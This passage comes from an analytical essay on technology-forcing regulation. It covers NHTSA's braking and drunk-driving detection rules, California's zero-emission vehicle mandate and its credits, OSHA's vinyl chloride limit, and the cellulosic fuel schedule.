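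In November 2024 NHTSA granted parts of the industry's petitions against the rule but kept its central demands. In January 2025 the Alliance asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the rule. No court had done so by November 24, 2026, when NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a plan to move the main deadline to September 2031. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The agency has also asked for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how often cars would brake by mistake, and it could weaken the requirements in response.

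The head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The agency cited early tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. But those cars went on sale four years before the compliance deadline. Existing products always fall short of a technology-forcing standard, so their failure cannot by itself justify a delay. The performance of the companies' prototypes and the effort the companies have made would be better evidence. The EPA had to examine both before it postponed the exhaust limits.

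Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule already gave companies more than five years to comply and most new cars had some form of the technology. The argument about existing technology is weak, since a system that slows a car in town may be far from able to stop it on a motorway. The argument about time is stronger, because NHTSA proposed the extension almost three years before the deadline, when companies could still improve their systems. Any company that had invested in meeting the original date also now stands to lose part of its advantage.

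### Drunk-driver detection

The same 2021 law, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, went further on drunk driving. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed 12,429 people in 2023. Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. A car could do this by monitoring how a person drives, measuring whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or both. The system had to work passively, without requiring the driver to blow into a tube.

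Congress set a deadline of November 15, 2024, for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA missed the first date. Its latest account, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), reports that no production car can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. A public-private research programme has worked on breath and touch sensors since 2008, and some states are testing a breath sensor in their own vehicles, but that version is not yet fully passive. Cameras can look for signs of impairment in a driver's eyes and face, though most existing systems are designed to detect tiredness or distraction. NHTSA's earlier notice, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), lists telling these conditions apart as an unsolved problem.

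False alarms are a serious obstacle because sober trips vastly outnumber drunk ones. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, or roughly one for every 1,800 trips. Suppose every car had a detector that was equally accurate for sober and drunk drivers:

| Accuracy | Sober trips wrongly stopped each year | Drunk trips missed each year | Share of all stops that are wrong |
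|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 1.3 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 64% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 13,000 | 15% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 1,300 | 2% |

At 99.9% accuracy, a sober driver who makes 1,000 trips a year would be stranded about once a year. NHTSA gives a lower figure for that accuracy, millions to tens of millions of errors, but doesn't show its calculation. A breath sensor might well do better than the table implies, because most drivers have drunk nothing and so are nowhere near the limit.

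A second test could also reduce the number of sober drivers wrongly stopped. If both tests were 99.9% accurate and their errors were independent, only about 227,000 sober trips a year would fail both, although drunk drivers would get two chances to pass. In practice the errors would often repeat, for example if a camera misread a particular person's face. NHTSA also knows of no technology claimed to be close to 99.9% accurate.

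This problem was less serious for exhaust limits, because a catalyst that worked slightly less well than planned let out only a little more pollution. A detector that is slightly too sensitive can leave a sober person unable to get home. Congress also had less evidence that detectors would work than it had for catalysts in 1970, when companies had already built converters that passed weaker official tests.

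The objective-test doctrine makes the rule harder still to write, because NHTSA's test must be precise enough for a manufacturer to know beforehand whether a car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it cannot finish the test procedure without production cars that have a suitable sensor, and none exist. Companies have no legal duty to build such cars until NHTSA finishes the rule. A government can end this deadlock by paying for prototypes and test equipment itself, as NHTSA has begun to do.

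The 2021 deadline also applied to NHTSA when it should have applied to car makers. Congress gave the agency a date for writing a rule, and car makers have no obligation under the law while the agency is late. In 1970, Congress told car makers directly how clean their exhaust had to be and by when, so they faced penalties even if the EPA was slow. NHTSA often misses its deadlines. Of the 22 rules Congress ordered from it between 2012 and 2015, it had finished six by 2022, all of them late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

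In its February 2026 report, NHTSA said it was committed to issuing the rule but gave no date. The agency had still not proposed a rule in late October, as Fix noted in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column critical of the mandate. Opponents in Congress have not stopped the rule, and in January the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for it, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026).

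## California's zero-emission vehicle mandate

In September 1990 California's Air Resources Board ordered the largest car makers in the state to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions by 1998. Unlike the drunk-driving law of 2021, this rule placed a duty on car makers from the start. But the board promised to review the rule every two years, and it loosened the requirement five times between 1996 and 2008. The mandate looked like a failure in its second decade, but it looks better now that California leads the country in electric cars.

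### A requirement that only battery cars could meet

*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) reconstructs how the rule came about from public records and about 50 interviews. Sperling had joined the California Air Resources Board, which adopted the rule, in 2007. Zero-emission vehicles had to make up at least 2% of each large company's sales of cars and light trucks from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. The rule fully applied to seven companies at first, including General Motors, Ford and Toyota. A company that missed its quota could pay $5,000 for each vehicle it was short.

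State law required the board's rules to be neutral between technologies, so the staff wrote a performance standard that mentioned only emissions. But every engine that burns fuel produces some exhaust. The staff told the board they expected only battery cars to qualify at first, and fuel-cell cars, which make electricity from hydrogen, to follow much later.

Don Drachand, who ran the board's motor vehicle division, demanded zero emissions because exhaust controls wear out and cars that rely on them pollute more as they age. Battery cars avoid this problem because they have no exhaust. But lead-acid batteries, the most practical type in 1990, stored so little energy that advanced prototypes typically went about 90 miles on a charge. The board's staff had concluded in an internal report that battery cars did not offer much promise, and their early drafts did not require any.

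General Motors changed their minds. In January 1990 its chairman, Roger Smith, unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype that he said could reach 60 mph in eight seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge. Smith also said the batteries would need replacing about every 20,000 miles, for $1,500, but many regulators and campaigners remembered the speech as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996. Collantes and Sperling think Drachand's test drive of the Impact mattered more than the speech. He already believed that the state would eventually have to require zero-emission cars, and the drive convinced him that a company could build a good one.

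Some people at General Motors had worried that regulators would use Smith's statements against the company. After the company showed what it could do, the board promptly required seven companies to do it, which is an example of the ratchet effect. Car makers also learned to be careful about showing off prototypes.

The prototype only partly met the pilot-scale condition for a technology-forcing standard, because the car worked but nobody had an affordable battery that lasted. The board's staff estimated that a battery car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol one, or $3,500 at most, and assumed that savings on maintenance would roughly pay for new batteries. Andrew Wortman, a board member with a background in industry, cited a study that put battery replacement at $3,000 to $4,000 every fifteen months. He moved to drop the mandate, but nobody seconded the motion.

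The staff also did not study whether people would buy the cars. The success of the catalytic converter encouraged them, but converters came with every new car, whereas customers could still choose a petrol car over an electric one. One person from the industry complained that the board was "mandating the way the customers would have to behave".

Car makers opposed the mandate only mildly in 1990. It was a small part of a larger programme with earlier deadlines, and senior managers at General Motors expected to negotiate the percentages down at the reviews.

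### General Motors and the Ovonic battery

The nickel-metal hydride battery, which a small Michigan company called Ovonic had developed for consumer electronics, was the best hope for a longer range. In 1992 Ovonic won the first grant from a battery research consortium that the US Department of Energy had set up after the mandate. Two years later an Impact carrying an Ovonic battery drove more than 200 miles on one charge.

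General Motors then formed a joint venture with Ovonic and took a 60% stake. Eisler (2021), in *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle*, argues that the company did this to undo the mandate. In his account, its leaders wanted to control the battery patents and then build a small number of impressive but costly cars to persuade regulators that the battery problem had no affordable solution. General Motors provided start-up money but left Ovonic to cut the battery's cost largely on its own.

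Eisler relies heavily on the private papers of two men who had reason to resent General Motors. Stanford Ovshinsky founded Ovonic, and Robert Stempel became chairman of Ovonic's parent company after General Motors had removed him as chief executive. Their papers are better evidence of how General Motors treated Ovonic, its partner, than of what General Motors' leaders intended.

Eisler's account also shows that the technical problems were real. Ovonic was charging about $6,000 per kilowatt-hour for prototypes, and the consortium's target was $150. By mid-1995 General Motors doubted that the first production batteries would get down to even $500 per kilowatt-hour, or $15,000 for a 30-kilowatt-hour battery. The batteries overheated in warm weather and lost charge when the car was parked.

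Reliability was another difficulty, because the cells were connected in series and one bad cell could disable the whole battery. Toyota had this problem with a 240-cell battery. If each cell had a 99.9% chance of working, only about 79% of the batteries would work. Toyota and its supplier Matsushita, which owned the Panasonic brand, traced many failures to metal dust and lint in the factory and had to tighten their quality control.

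A patent dispute further delayed the better battery. Matsushita had a licence from Ovonic, but the companies disagreed about whether it covered batteries for cars. When Toyota announced in January 1996 that it would test electric cars with Matsushita's batteries in California, Ovonic threatened legal action, and the companies sued each other. Ovonic won in 1997, which restricted Matsushita to an older chemistry that stored about 10% less energy per kilogram.

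General Motors sold its share of the joint venture to the oil company Texaco in 2000. GM had made about 1,100 of its electric cars, by then called the EV-1, most of them with lead-acid batteries.

Even if General Motors did not set out to fail, it had little reason to produce a cheap, popular electric car. The board reviewed the 10% requirement every two years, and the case for relaxing it was stronger if electric cars were still expensive.

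### Five retreats and a lawsuit

| Decision | What changed |
|---|---|
| Board, 1996 | No percentage requirement until 2003, when 10% would still apply |
| Board, 1998 | Very clean cars with some exhaust could supply up to 6 of the 10 percentage points |
| Board, 2001 | Only 2 of the 10 points had to come from cars with no exhaust at all |
| Board, 2003 | Start moved to 2005, and companies could build a few fuel-cell cars instead |
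| Board, 2008 | Number of fully zero-emission cars required for 2012 to 2014 cut from 25,000 to 7,500, with plug-in hybrids making up the difference |

When the board first weakened the mandate, the car makers agreed in return to build 1,800 zero-emission cars between 1998 and 2000 and to meet stricter limits on their other cars. The original 2% requirement would have meant roughly 20,000 electric cars a year. The board therefore gave up most of the production that might have made batteries cheaper, although the companies could not have sold many electric cars at the prices of the time without heavy losses.

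*California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program* (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, 1999) analysed the 1998 change, which suited Toyota well. In December 1997 the company had begun producing the Prius, a hybrid that combines a petrol engine with an electric motor and a small battery. The engine recharges the battery, which Toyota designed to last as long as the car, so owners would not face the replacement bills that had worried Wortman.

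Rewarding hybrids, a concession meant to make the rule easier to meet, also gave the mandate's opponents a legal argument. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and several car dealers sued, claiming that California was regulating fuel economy, which federal law reserves to the national government. In June 2002 a federal judge in Fresno stopped the state from enforcing the 2001 version on 2003 and 2004 models. The following year the board removed the references to fuel economy, delayed the start and offered the fuel-cell option, under which the whole industry needed only about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008. The companies then dropped their suits.

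Collantes (2005), in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, used game theory to model the board and competing car makers, and concluded that competition tends to stop companies from colluding. The battery story only partly supports this, because companies competing for customers can still share an interest in a looser rule. General Motors and Toyota fought over patents and designed very different cars, but according to Eisler both wanted to weaken the idea that a zero-emission car had to run on batteries alone.

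### How credits work

The rule let companies comply by buying credits instead of building the cars themselves. A company earned a credit for each zero-emission car it sold, and could sell the credit to another company or save it for later years at a reduced value. Small manufacturers were exempt from the requirement but could still earn and sell credits.

Suppose a large company sells 100,000 cars a year in California when the requirement is 2%. It needs 2,000 credits but sells only 1,500 electric cars, and it would lose $12,000 on each additional one. A small company that makes only electric cars offers its 500 spare credits at $4,000 each.

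| How the large company covers its 500 missing cars | Cost |
|---|---|
| Sell 500 more electric cars at a loss | $6 million |
| Pay the $5,000 penalty on each | $2.5 million |
| Buy 500 credits at $4,000 | $2 million |

The large company buys the credits, and the small one earns $2 million on top of what its customers paid. The penalty limits the price of a credit, because no company would pay more than $5,000 to avoid a $5,000 fine. If many companies have credits to spare, the price can fall to almost nothing.

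Trading complicates the weak version of the cap claim. The small company isn't required to make any electric cars, but it has a reason to make many because it can sell the credits. However, each credit it sells lets the large company make one fewer electric car, so the industry total can still stop at 2%.

For models from 2018 onwards, a battery car earned half a credit plus one-hundredth of a credit for every mile of range in the official test, up to four credits. A car with a range of 250 miles therefore earned three. The requirement for 2025 was 22 credits for every 100 cars sold, which a company could meet if about seven of every 100 cars it sold had that range.

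The penalty of $5,000 for each missing car also limited how much pressure the original rule could apply. In 1995, General Motors thought a battery might cost $15,000. A company that sold no electric cars would have paid an average of $100 for each car it sold in California under the 2% requirement, and $500 under the 10% requirement. Companies may still have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of paying, and other states were becoming interested in the mandate.

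### Did the mandate improve batteries?

By the early 2000s, most assessments of the mandate were unfavourable. In *Driving Emissions to Zero*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Dixon, Porche and Kulick (2002) found that battery cars cut pollution at a very high cost per ton, and they did not expect that cost to fall to a reasonable level soon.

Louise Bedsworth and Margaret Taylor found that the mandate had done little to make companies improve the cost or performance of battery cars (Public Policy Institute of California, 2007). The board had tied the rule to one advanced technology and overestimated how soon it would be ready. It then changed the rule repeatedly, and each change made companies less sure that anyone would need their inventions.

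In *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program*, Bedsworth and Taylor (2007) suggested that a technology-neutral programme might work better, for example one that also supported large improvements to ordinary cars. The Public Policy Institute of California reported that the mandate had still helped to bring thousands of extremely clean cars to California's roads, though not by the means its creators had intended.

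Supporters pointed to the mandate's side benefits. *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate* (Burke, Kurani and Kenney, 2000) lists nine kinds, including patents, research consortia, new businesses in California and the development of advanced vehicles. *Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Program*, the board's summary of the work, adds that efforts to comply had improved products the mandate did not cover. The board had paid for the research, and a list of patents and projects does not show how many would have existed without the mandate.

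The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A mandate can produce patents and better motors even if batteries remain too expensive, which is probably what happened in the 1990s. A stronger objection to the 2007 study is that it was published too early to include two later developments.

One was Panasonic's rise. Matsushita supplied the Prius battery, which by Eisler's account made it the world's largest producer of cells for electric vehicles. Renamed Panasonic, it then became the main cell supplier to Tesla, which made long-range electric cars popular. Tesla used lithium-ion cells instead of the Prius's nickel-metal hydride, so only Panasonic's experience of manufacturing for cars carried over.

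The other was Tesla's income from credits. In the first quarter of 2013 the company reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, but it would have reported a loss without the roughly $68 million it made from selling zero-emission credits. In 2020 its revenue from all regulatory credits, including those from other American and European programmes, was $1.6 billion, more than twice its net profit. Rival car makers were paying Tesla to develop the product that threatened them. California's catalyst suppliers had hoped for this kind of reward in 1964 but never received it.

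### What else made electric cars possible

Battery prices fell mainly for reasons other than the mandate. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991, and sales of batteries for laptops and phones then funded years of improvement. Tesla's first car, launched in 2008, used 6,831 cells of a type made for laptops.

Governments also spent heavily. The US government lent Tesla $465 million in 2010 and gave buyers of electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. China's support for electric vehicles was far larger, at about $231 billion from 2009 to 2023, according to an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Chinese companies now make most of the world's car batteries.

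Chinese officials partly modelled their credit system for electric cars on California's, however, so China's policy is not entirely a separate cause. The mandate may have had more influence as an example abroad than as a requirement in California.

Of the results credited to the mandate, the battery cars of the late 1990s are the most likely to have depended on it. Car makers called them "compliance cars" and lost money on them, so they probably would not have built as many without a rule. General Motors is a partial exception, because it had expected the Impact to make up about 0.5% of its sales with or without a mandate. These cars are evidence against the strong version of the cap claim, but they are weaker evidence than the catalytic converter because the companies made so few.

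The mandate was only one of several reasons Toyota built the Prius. The company also wanted to benefit from its lead in fuel economy, and it was watching an American research programme on efficient cars. Eisler reports that Toyota brought production forward by a year so the launch would coincide with the Kyoto climate conference. Tesla had developed its cars before it earned much from credits, but the money probably helped it survive and expand. The mandate contributed least to the cheap lithium-ion battery, which the later sales depended on.

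### The 2035 rule and Congress

By the early 2020s, sales of zero-emission cars exceeded what the mandate required. In 2023 they made up about a quarter of new cars sold in California, counting plug-in hybrids as the state does, which was far more than the credit formula required. Individual companies still bought credits, but the industry as a whole was selling the extra cars because people wanted them, so these extra sales do not refute the weak version of the cap claim.

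In August 2022 the board adopted a much steeper schedule that required zero-emission vehicles to make up 35% of new sales for 2026 models, 68% by 2030 and 100% by 2035. Plug-in hybrids could meet up to a fifth of the requirement. Because dozens of electric models were already on sale, the rule was not technology-forcing in the way the 1990 rule was, and the difficulty was persuading enough people to buy them.

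California needs a waiver from the EPA to set its own car standards, and the agency granted one for the 2035 rule in December 2024. In 2025 Congress cancelled that waiver and two others for trucks. It used the Congressional Review Act, under which a simple majority of the Senate can repeal a federal regulation. Toyota, General Motors and other car makers had lobbied for relief (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). California challenged the repeal in court, and the case was still pending in September 2026.

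The dispute has since spread to California's older standards. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, granted between 2009 and 2024. Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the move on September 2, ruling that California was likely to win its case. The Act covers rules but generally not orders about a particular case, and the EPA had said for decades that the waivers were not rules (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). Seventeen other states have adopted California's standards, so the outcome matters to them too.

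Zero-emission vehicles made up 19.1% of new car sales in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3 as 12,000 Drivers Benefit* (2026). The share was about 29% a year earlier, when buyers were rushing to claim the federal tax credit before it ended. Ordinary hybrids took a record 22.8% of new registrations in the first nine months of 2026, while electric car registrations fell, according to Claims Journal's *California Hybrid Market Share Hits Record as EV Registrations Decline* (2026).

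The 2035 rule had called for 35% at this point, although companies could have used credits and other allowances to cover part of the gap. Sales might have been higher if the rule had survived, but the end of the tax credit would have reduced them anyway. In August the state began taking $3,500 off the price of a buyer's first new electric car, according to *Newsom* (2026), a report of an announcement by the governor's office.

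### Giving way, and when to judge

Car makers that expected the California Air Resources Board to weaken its mandate were right in 1996, and they have been right most of the time since. The delays hurt companies like the battery maker Ovonic, which had prepared for a market that the board kept postponing. After the board first backed down, car makers were left with only an agreement to build 1,800 cars. The EPA also delayed its exhaust limits in the 1970s, but the temporary limits it set in 1973 were strict enough to put catalysts on every new car sold in California.

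If the board had held firm, however, most companies would probably have paid the penalty instead of selling 20,000 electric cars a year, because batteries cost $15,000. A firm requirement might still have kept the price of credits close to $5,000 and given a specialist manufacturer an income a decade before Tesla had one. It is doubtful that anyone could have built a viable business on that income with the batteries of 1998.

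The board kept the mandate in its regulations, so when lithium-ion batteries became good enough, California already had a requirement and a credit system that let a new company profit from it. If the legislature had repealed the rule in 1996, it would have had to overcome opposition to it again.

Critics who judged the mandate after ten or fifteen years were right about the batteries available at the time and right that it had missed its schedule. Zero-emission vehicles did not reach 10% of California's new car sales until 2021, eighteen years late, even counting plug-in hybrids. But the critics may have been wrong to assume that the mandate had no further use because it had not produced a cheap battery.

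The mandate's effect is also hard to isolate after more than thirty years, because many other causes have had time to act. Fully electric cars made up 16.3% of new sales in California in the third quarter of 2026 and 6.4% nationally, the California Energy Commission reports. Californians buy roughly one in nine new cars sold in the United States, so the share in the rest of the country must have been about 5%. Some of that gap comes from the state's subsidies, its many chargers and its expensive petrol. The comparison also cannot show whether the mandate helped to create the modern electric car, because any technology it encouraged was sold in other states too.

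## Vinyl chloride and cellulosic fuel: one mandate met, one missed

Two other American mandates had clearer results than California's battery-car rule. In 1974 the federal government ordered plastics factories to cut workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that causes cancer, to a level no factory had reached. The industry complied within 18 months. In 2007 Congress ordered oil refiners to use rapidly growing amounts of cellulosic fuel, which is made from inedible plant matter. The law called for 16 billion gallons in 2022, but the EPA had to cut that year's requirement to 0.63 billion because nobody was making enough.

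### Cancer in the PVC plants

Vinyl chloride gas is the raw material for PVC, the plastic in many pipes, floors and cables. In the early 1970s, about 1,500 Americans worked in plants that made the gas, and another 5,000 worked in plants that turned it into PVC resin inside large vessels. Workers at many companies breathed high concentrations of the gas when they climbed into these vessels to chip residue off the walls.

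In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich told federal health officials that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a liver cancer that struck no more than 20 to 30 people a year. Other companies soon reported more cases, and the death toll reached 13. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting on a federal appeals court, gave this history in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975) and accused the industry of "continued procrastination". Dow Chemical had recommended a vinyl chloride limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) in 1961, after finding liver damage in animals, but the industry kept to 500. In early 1973 companies learned that European researchers had found tumours in rats at 250 ppm, but did not tell the government for about six months.

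The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for vinyl chloride from 500 to 50 ppm in April 1974 as an emergency measure. Four days later, a laboratory reported that mice exposed to 50 ppm had developed the same liver cancer as exposed workers. No expert could name a safe level, so in October OSHA adopted a limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours. This was about the lowest concentration instruments could detect.

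### "Not restricted by the status quo"

Foster D. Snell, a consulting firm hired by the Labor Department, doubted that engineers could get average exposure in PVC plants below 10 to 15 ppm. It expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise by 4% if the limit for plants making the gas was 2 to 5 ppm, but by 72% if the limit was the lowest detectable level. Industry representatives suggested that most plants might not survive. *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, a page from the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign that collects industry warnings about regulation, quotes one statement that "a valuable industry may disappear".

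OSHA admitted that no manufacturer had reached 1 ppm, and that plants would not soon reach it for every job. It predicted that they would eventually reach that level for most jobs, most of the time. Its best evidence was that Goodrich had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year. The starting averages were already below the emergency limit, so Goodrich was probably responding to the deaths and the prospect of a stricter rule.

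The manufacturers sued, arguing that the law allowed only feasible standards. The court upheld the rule in January 1975. Clark wrote that OSHA was "not restricted by the status quo" and could require companies to develop new technology, citing the 1972 airbag ruling. He thought the companies needed more faith in their own abilities, since they had also predicted that the 50 ppm limit would be impossible to meet and then improved within weeks.

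Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* said the court had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply. But the judges did not need to settle the engineering question, because the rule had a fallback. If engineers could not get the air below 1 ppm, the company had to lower the level as far as was feasible and give its workers respirators. Clark added that OSHA could amend the standard for companies that failed for reasons beyond their control.

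### What compliance cost

Twenty years later, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, compared OSHA's forecasts with what had happened. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) reports that the vinyl chloride industry complied fully within 18 months of the rule's adoption, although the rule had allowed seven years. The consultant had forecast a total cost of about $1 billion, but companies spent between $228 million and $278 million. Production capacity shrank slightly, and there was little sign of financial strain.

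OSHA had expected most of the methods companies used. They sealed leaks, improved ventilation, automated some of the work and changed the design and chemistry of their reactors. They also adopted stripping, a method the forecasts had missed, which removes leftover vinyl chloride from the resin. It came onto the market within a year of the rule and improved production as well as safety.

This is good evidence against the strong version of the cap claim. The deaths alone might have prompted some of the work, but the industry had ignored earlier warnings for more than a decade. However, respirators counted toward compliance, so a plant could comply fully while the air in parts of it stayed above 1 ppm. The spending figures come from a survey of the companies, and at least one of them, Union Carbide, later petitioned OSHA to remove what it called "unnecessary and costly restrictions".

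The Office of Technology Assessment looked at four other limits on workplace exposure, in each case focusing on one industry:

| Rule and industry | Forecast cost | Actual spending | Did the industry meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974, plastics plants | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Yes |
| Cotton dust, 1978, textile mills | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Yes |
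| Lead, 1978, recycling smelters | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by early 1994 | No |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984, hospitals | $24 million a year | Somewhat more than forecast | Yes, and most went well below it |
| Formaldehyde, 1987, metal foundries | $11 million a year | About $6 million a year | Yes |

OSHA has to convince judges that a rule is feasible, so it usually bases its estimates on well-known methods, such as adding fans and enclosing machines. Companies often find cheaper methods. Most foundries, for example, switched to resins with less formaldehyde. Textile mills, already under pressure from foreign competitors, bought faster machines that also produced less dust.

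The smelters, which recover lead from old batteries, spent far less than forecast because they did not make the changes needed to meet the new limit. OSHA had cut the limit on lead in the air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and given the smelters five years to comply. It knew that ordinary methods might not be enough and was counting on new smelting technology. The only American smelter to use one new process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process never got beyond the planning stage. The price of lead also collapsed, which left the smelters with less money to invest. In 1994 most of them still exceeded even the old limit, and OSHA had largely tolerated this. Workers still ended up with much less lead in their blood because of respirators, better hygiene and falling pollution outside the plants.

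A rule can therefore cost less than forecast either because companies found a better method or because they never complied, so the cost comparison means little unless someone has also measured the pollution in the air.

About three-quarters of the hospitals, which used ethylene oxide to sterilise equipment, cut exposure well below the new limit. Managers were still worried about the health risks and future lawsuits. This is some of the best evidence against the weak version of the cap claim, but it isn't conclusive. The prospect of a lawsuit is also a legal incentive, and some experts had pressed OSHA for a limit ten times stricter, so hospitals had reason to expect one.

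### A schedule for a fuel that nobody sold

Most American ethanol comes from corn starch, which is easy to ferment. Cellulosic ethanol comes from tough plant material, such as grass and farm waste, whose sugars are much harder to release. When Congress expanded the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2007, no company was producing cellulosic fuel on a commercial scale. Congress still set yearly volumes that refiners and fuel importers would have to buy, rising from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022.

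Congress also required the EPA to estimate each year how much cellulosic fuel companies would produce the next year, and to lower the requirement to that estimate if it was below the scheduled amount. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2022), EPA's *Renewable Fuel Annual Standards* and the 2013 court ruling discussed below.

| Year | Volume in the 2007 law (million gallons) | Requirement the EPA set (million gallons) |
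|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45, until a court rejected it |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 |

Cellulosic fuel output was zero in both 2010 and 2011. The EPA later revised the 2020 requirement to match the amount people had used (Congressional Research Service, 2022), so it is a fair measure of real use. The revised requirement was about 5% of what Congress had scheduled.

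Even these figures overstate the technology's progress, because most of the fuel isn't the liquid that the law's supporters had hoped for. The EPA also counts natural gas used in vehicles if it is made from biogas, which decaying organic waste gives off. Fuel producers earn a credit for each gallon or its energy equivalent. In December 2022 they earned about 57 million cellulosic credits, of which fewer than 280,000, or about half of one percent, were for American cellulosic ethanol, according to EPA data reported by Biodiesel Magazine.

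In its latest rule, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), EPA expects biogas to remain the main source of cellulosic fuel through 2027. The number of vehicles that can run on biogas now limits how much of it counts toward the mandate. EPA also had to cut the 2025 requirement from 1.38 billion gallons to 1.21 billion, and it has set the 2027 requirement at 1.43 billion, according to its *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026).

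### Waiver credits and the 2013 ruling

Whenever the EPA lowers the cellulosic requirement, it has to offer waiver credits, which refiners can buy instead of the fuel. Before adjusting for inflation, the law sets a credit's price per gallon at 25 cents or $3.00 minus the wholesale price of petrol, whichever is greater. A credit would cost $1.00 when petrol costs $2.00. The credits stop a shortage from driving the price of cellulosic fuel to extreme levels, but they also limit what refiners will pay for the fuel itself.

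If the EPA's estimate is too high, refiners have to buy credits for fuel that does not exist. This happened in 2010 and 2011. Refiners could carry a shortfall from 2010 into the next year, but nobody made any cellulosic fuel in 2011 either. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sued over the estimate for 2012.

The EPA said it was balancing the uncertainty of its estimate against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit ruled that Congress had asked for a neutral prediction, so the agency could not deliberately risk guessing too high to encourage producers.

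The EPA could not rely on earlier cases upholding technology-forcing standards, because in those cases the government had pressured the industry that had the expertise. Williams summed up the cellulosic fuel mandate as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The mandate pressured refiners, while the fuel producers had the knowledge, the plants and the chance of profit.

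This is a good objection to the EPA's estimate, but it does not rule out every penalty on customers. The 1970 exhaust law encouraged catalyst suppliers to invent by penalising their customers, the car makers. Refiners, which have plenty of money and chemical engineers, could have invested in cellulosic plants, but they had little reason to when they could buy credits. At $1.00 each, the credits for 2011 would have cost the whole refining industry $6.6 million.

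The ruling also made clear that the mandate had become a technology-following rule. The 2007 schedule was technology-forcing, but each year's actual requirement was the EPA's neutral estimate of what producers would achieve.

### Why the results differed

| | Vinyl chloride | Cellulosic fuel |
|---|---|---|
| How near the technology was | No plant had reached 1 ppm, but many useful methods were already available | No commercial production |
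| Who had to invent | Mainly the companies that ran the plants | New fuel companies |
| Who paid for failure | The same companies | Refiners |
| How officials measured compliance | Air samples, close to the limit of detection | Gallons, or the equivalent in gas |
| What happened if the technology fell short | Workers wore respirators | The EPA lowered the requirement, and refiners could buy credits |

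The most important difference was probably how far each industry was from the technology it needed. PVC makers could lower exposure through many small improvements and measure their progress along the way. A fuel company had nothing to sell until it got a whole new process working at a price someone would pay.

Penalizing refiners was unfair, but it is a weaker explanation for the failure. Fuel producers had a nearly guaranteed market, because the EPA would raise the requirement to cover whatever it expected them to make. They still produced almost nothing in the early years. Congress could not easily have fined the producers instead, since a company could avoid the fine by staying out of the business. Leaving was harder for the vinyl chloride companies, which already had plants and customers to lose.

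Measurement was not the main difficulty in either case. Instruments could measure vinyl chloride at 1 ppm only to within about 50%, but that was accurate enough to show whether a plant had come down from 12 ppm. Gallons of fuel are easy to count, but the cellulosic total depends on which fuels officials decide to include, as the biogas figures show.

A company that missed the vinyl chloride target had to buy respirators and accept slower, clumsier work. Companies wanted to avoid this penalty, and it was more credible than a threat to close the industry because it was not so severe that OSHA would hesitate to enforce it. But a fallback like this gives companies a reason to innovate only if it costs them more than innovating would. The same fallback may have weakened the lead rule, because smelters found it cheaper to rely on respirators and hygiene than to rebuild their plants.

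### Which cases people remember

Supporters of regulation often cite vinyl chloride and opponents can cite cellulosic fuel, but neither case shows how often technology-forcing standards succeed. Suppose governments set ten such standards and five succeed. If writers cover 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, a reader will hear about four successes and one failure, and may conclude that the method nearly always works.

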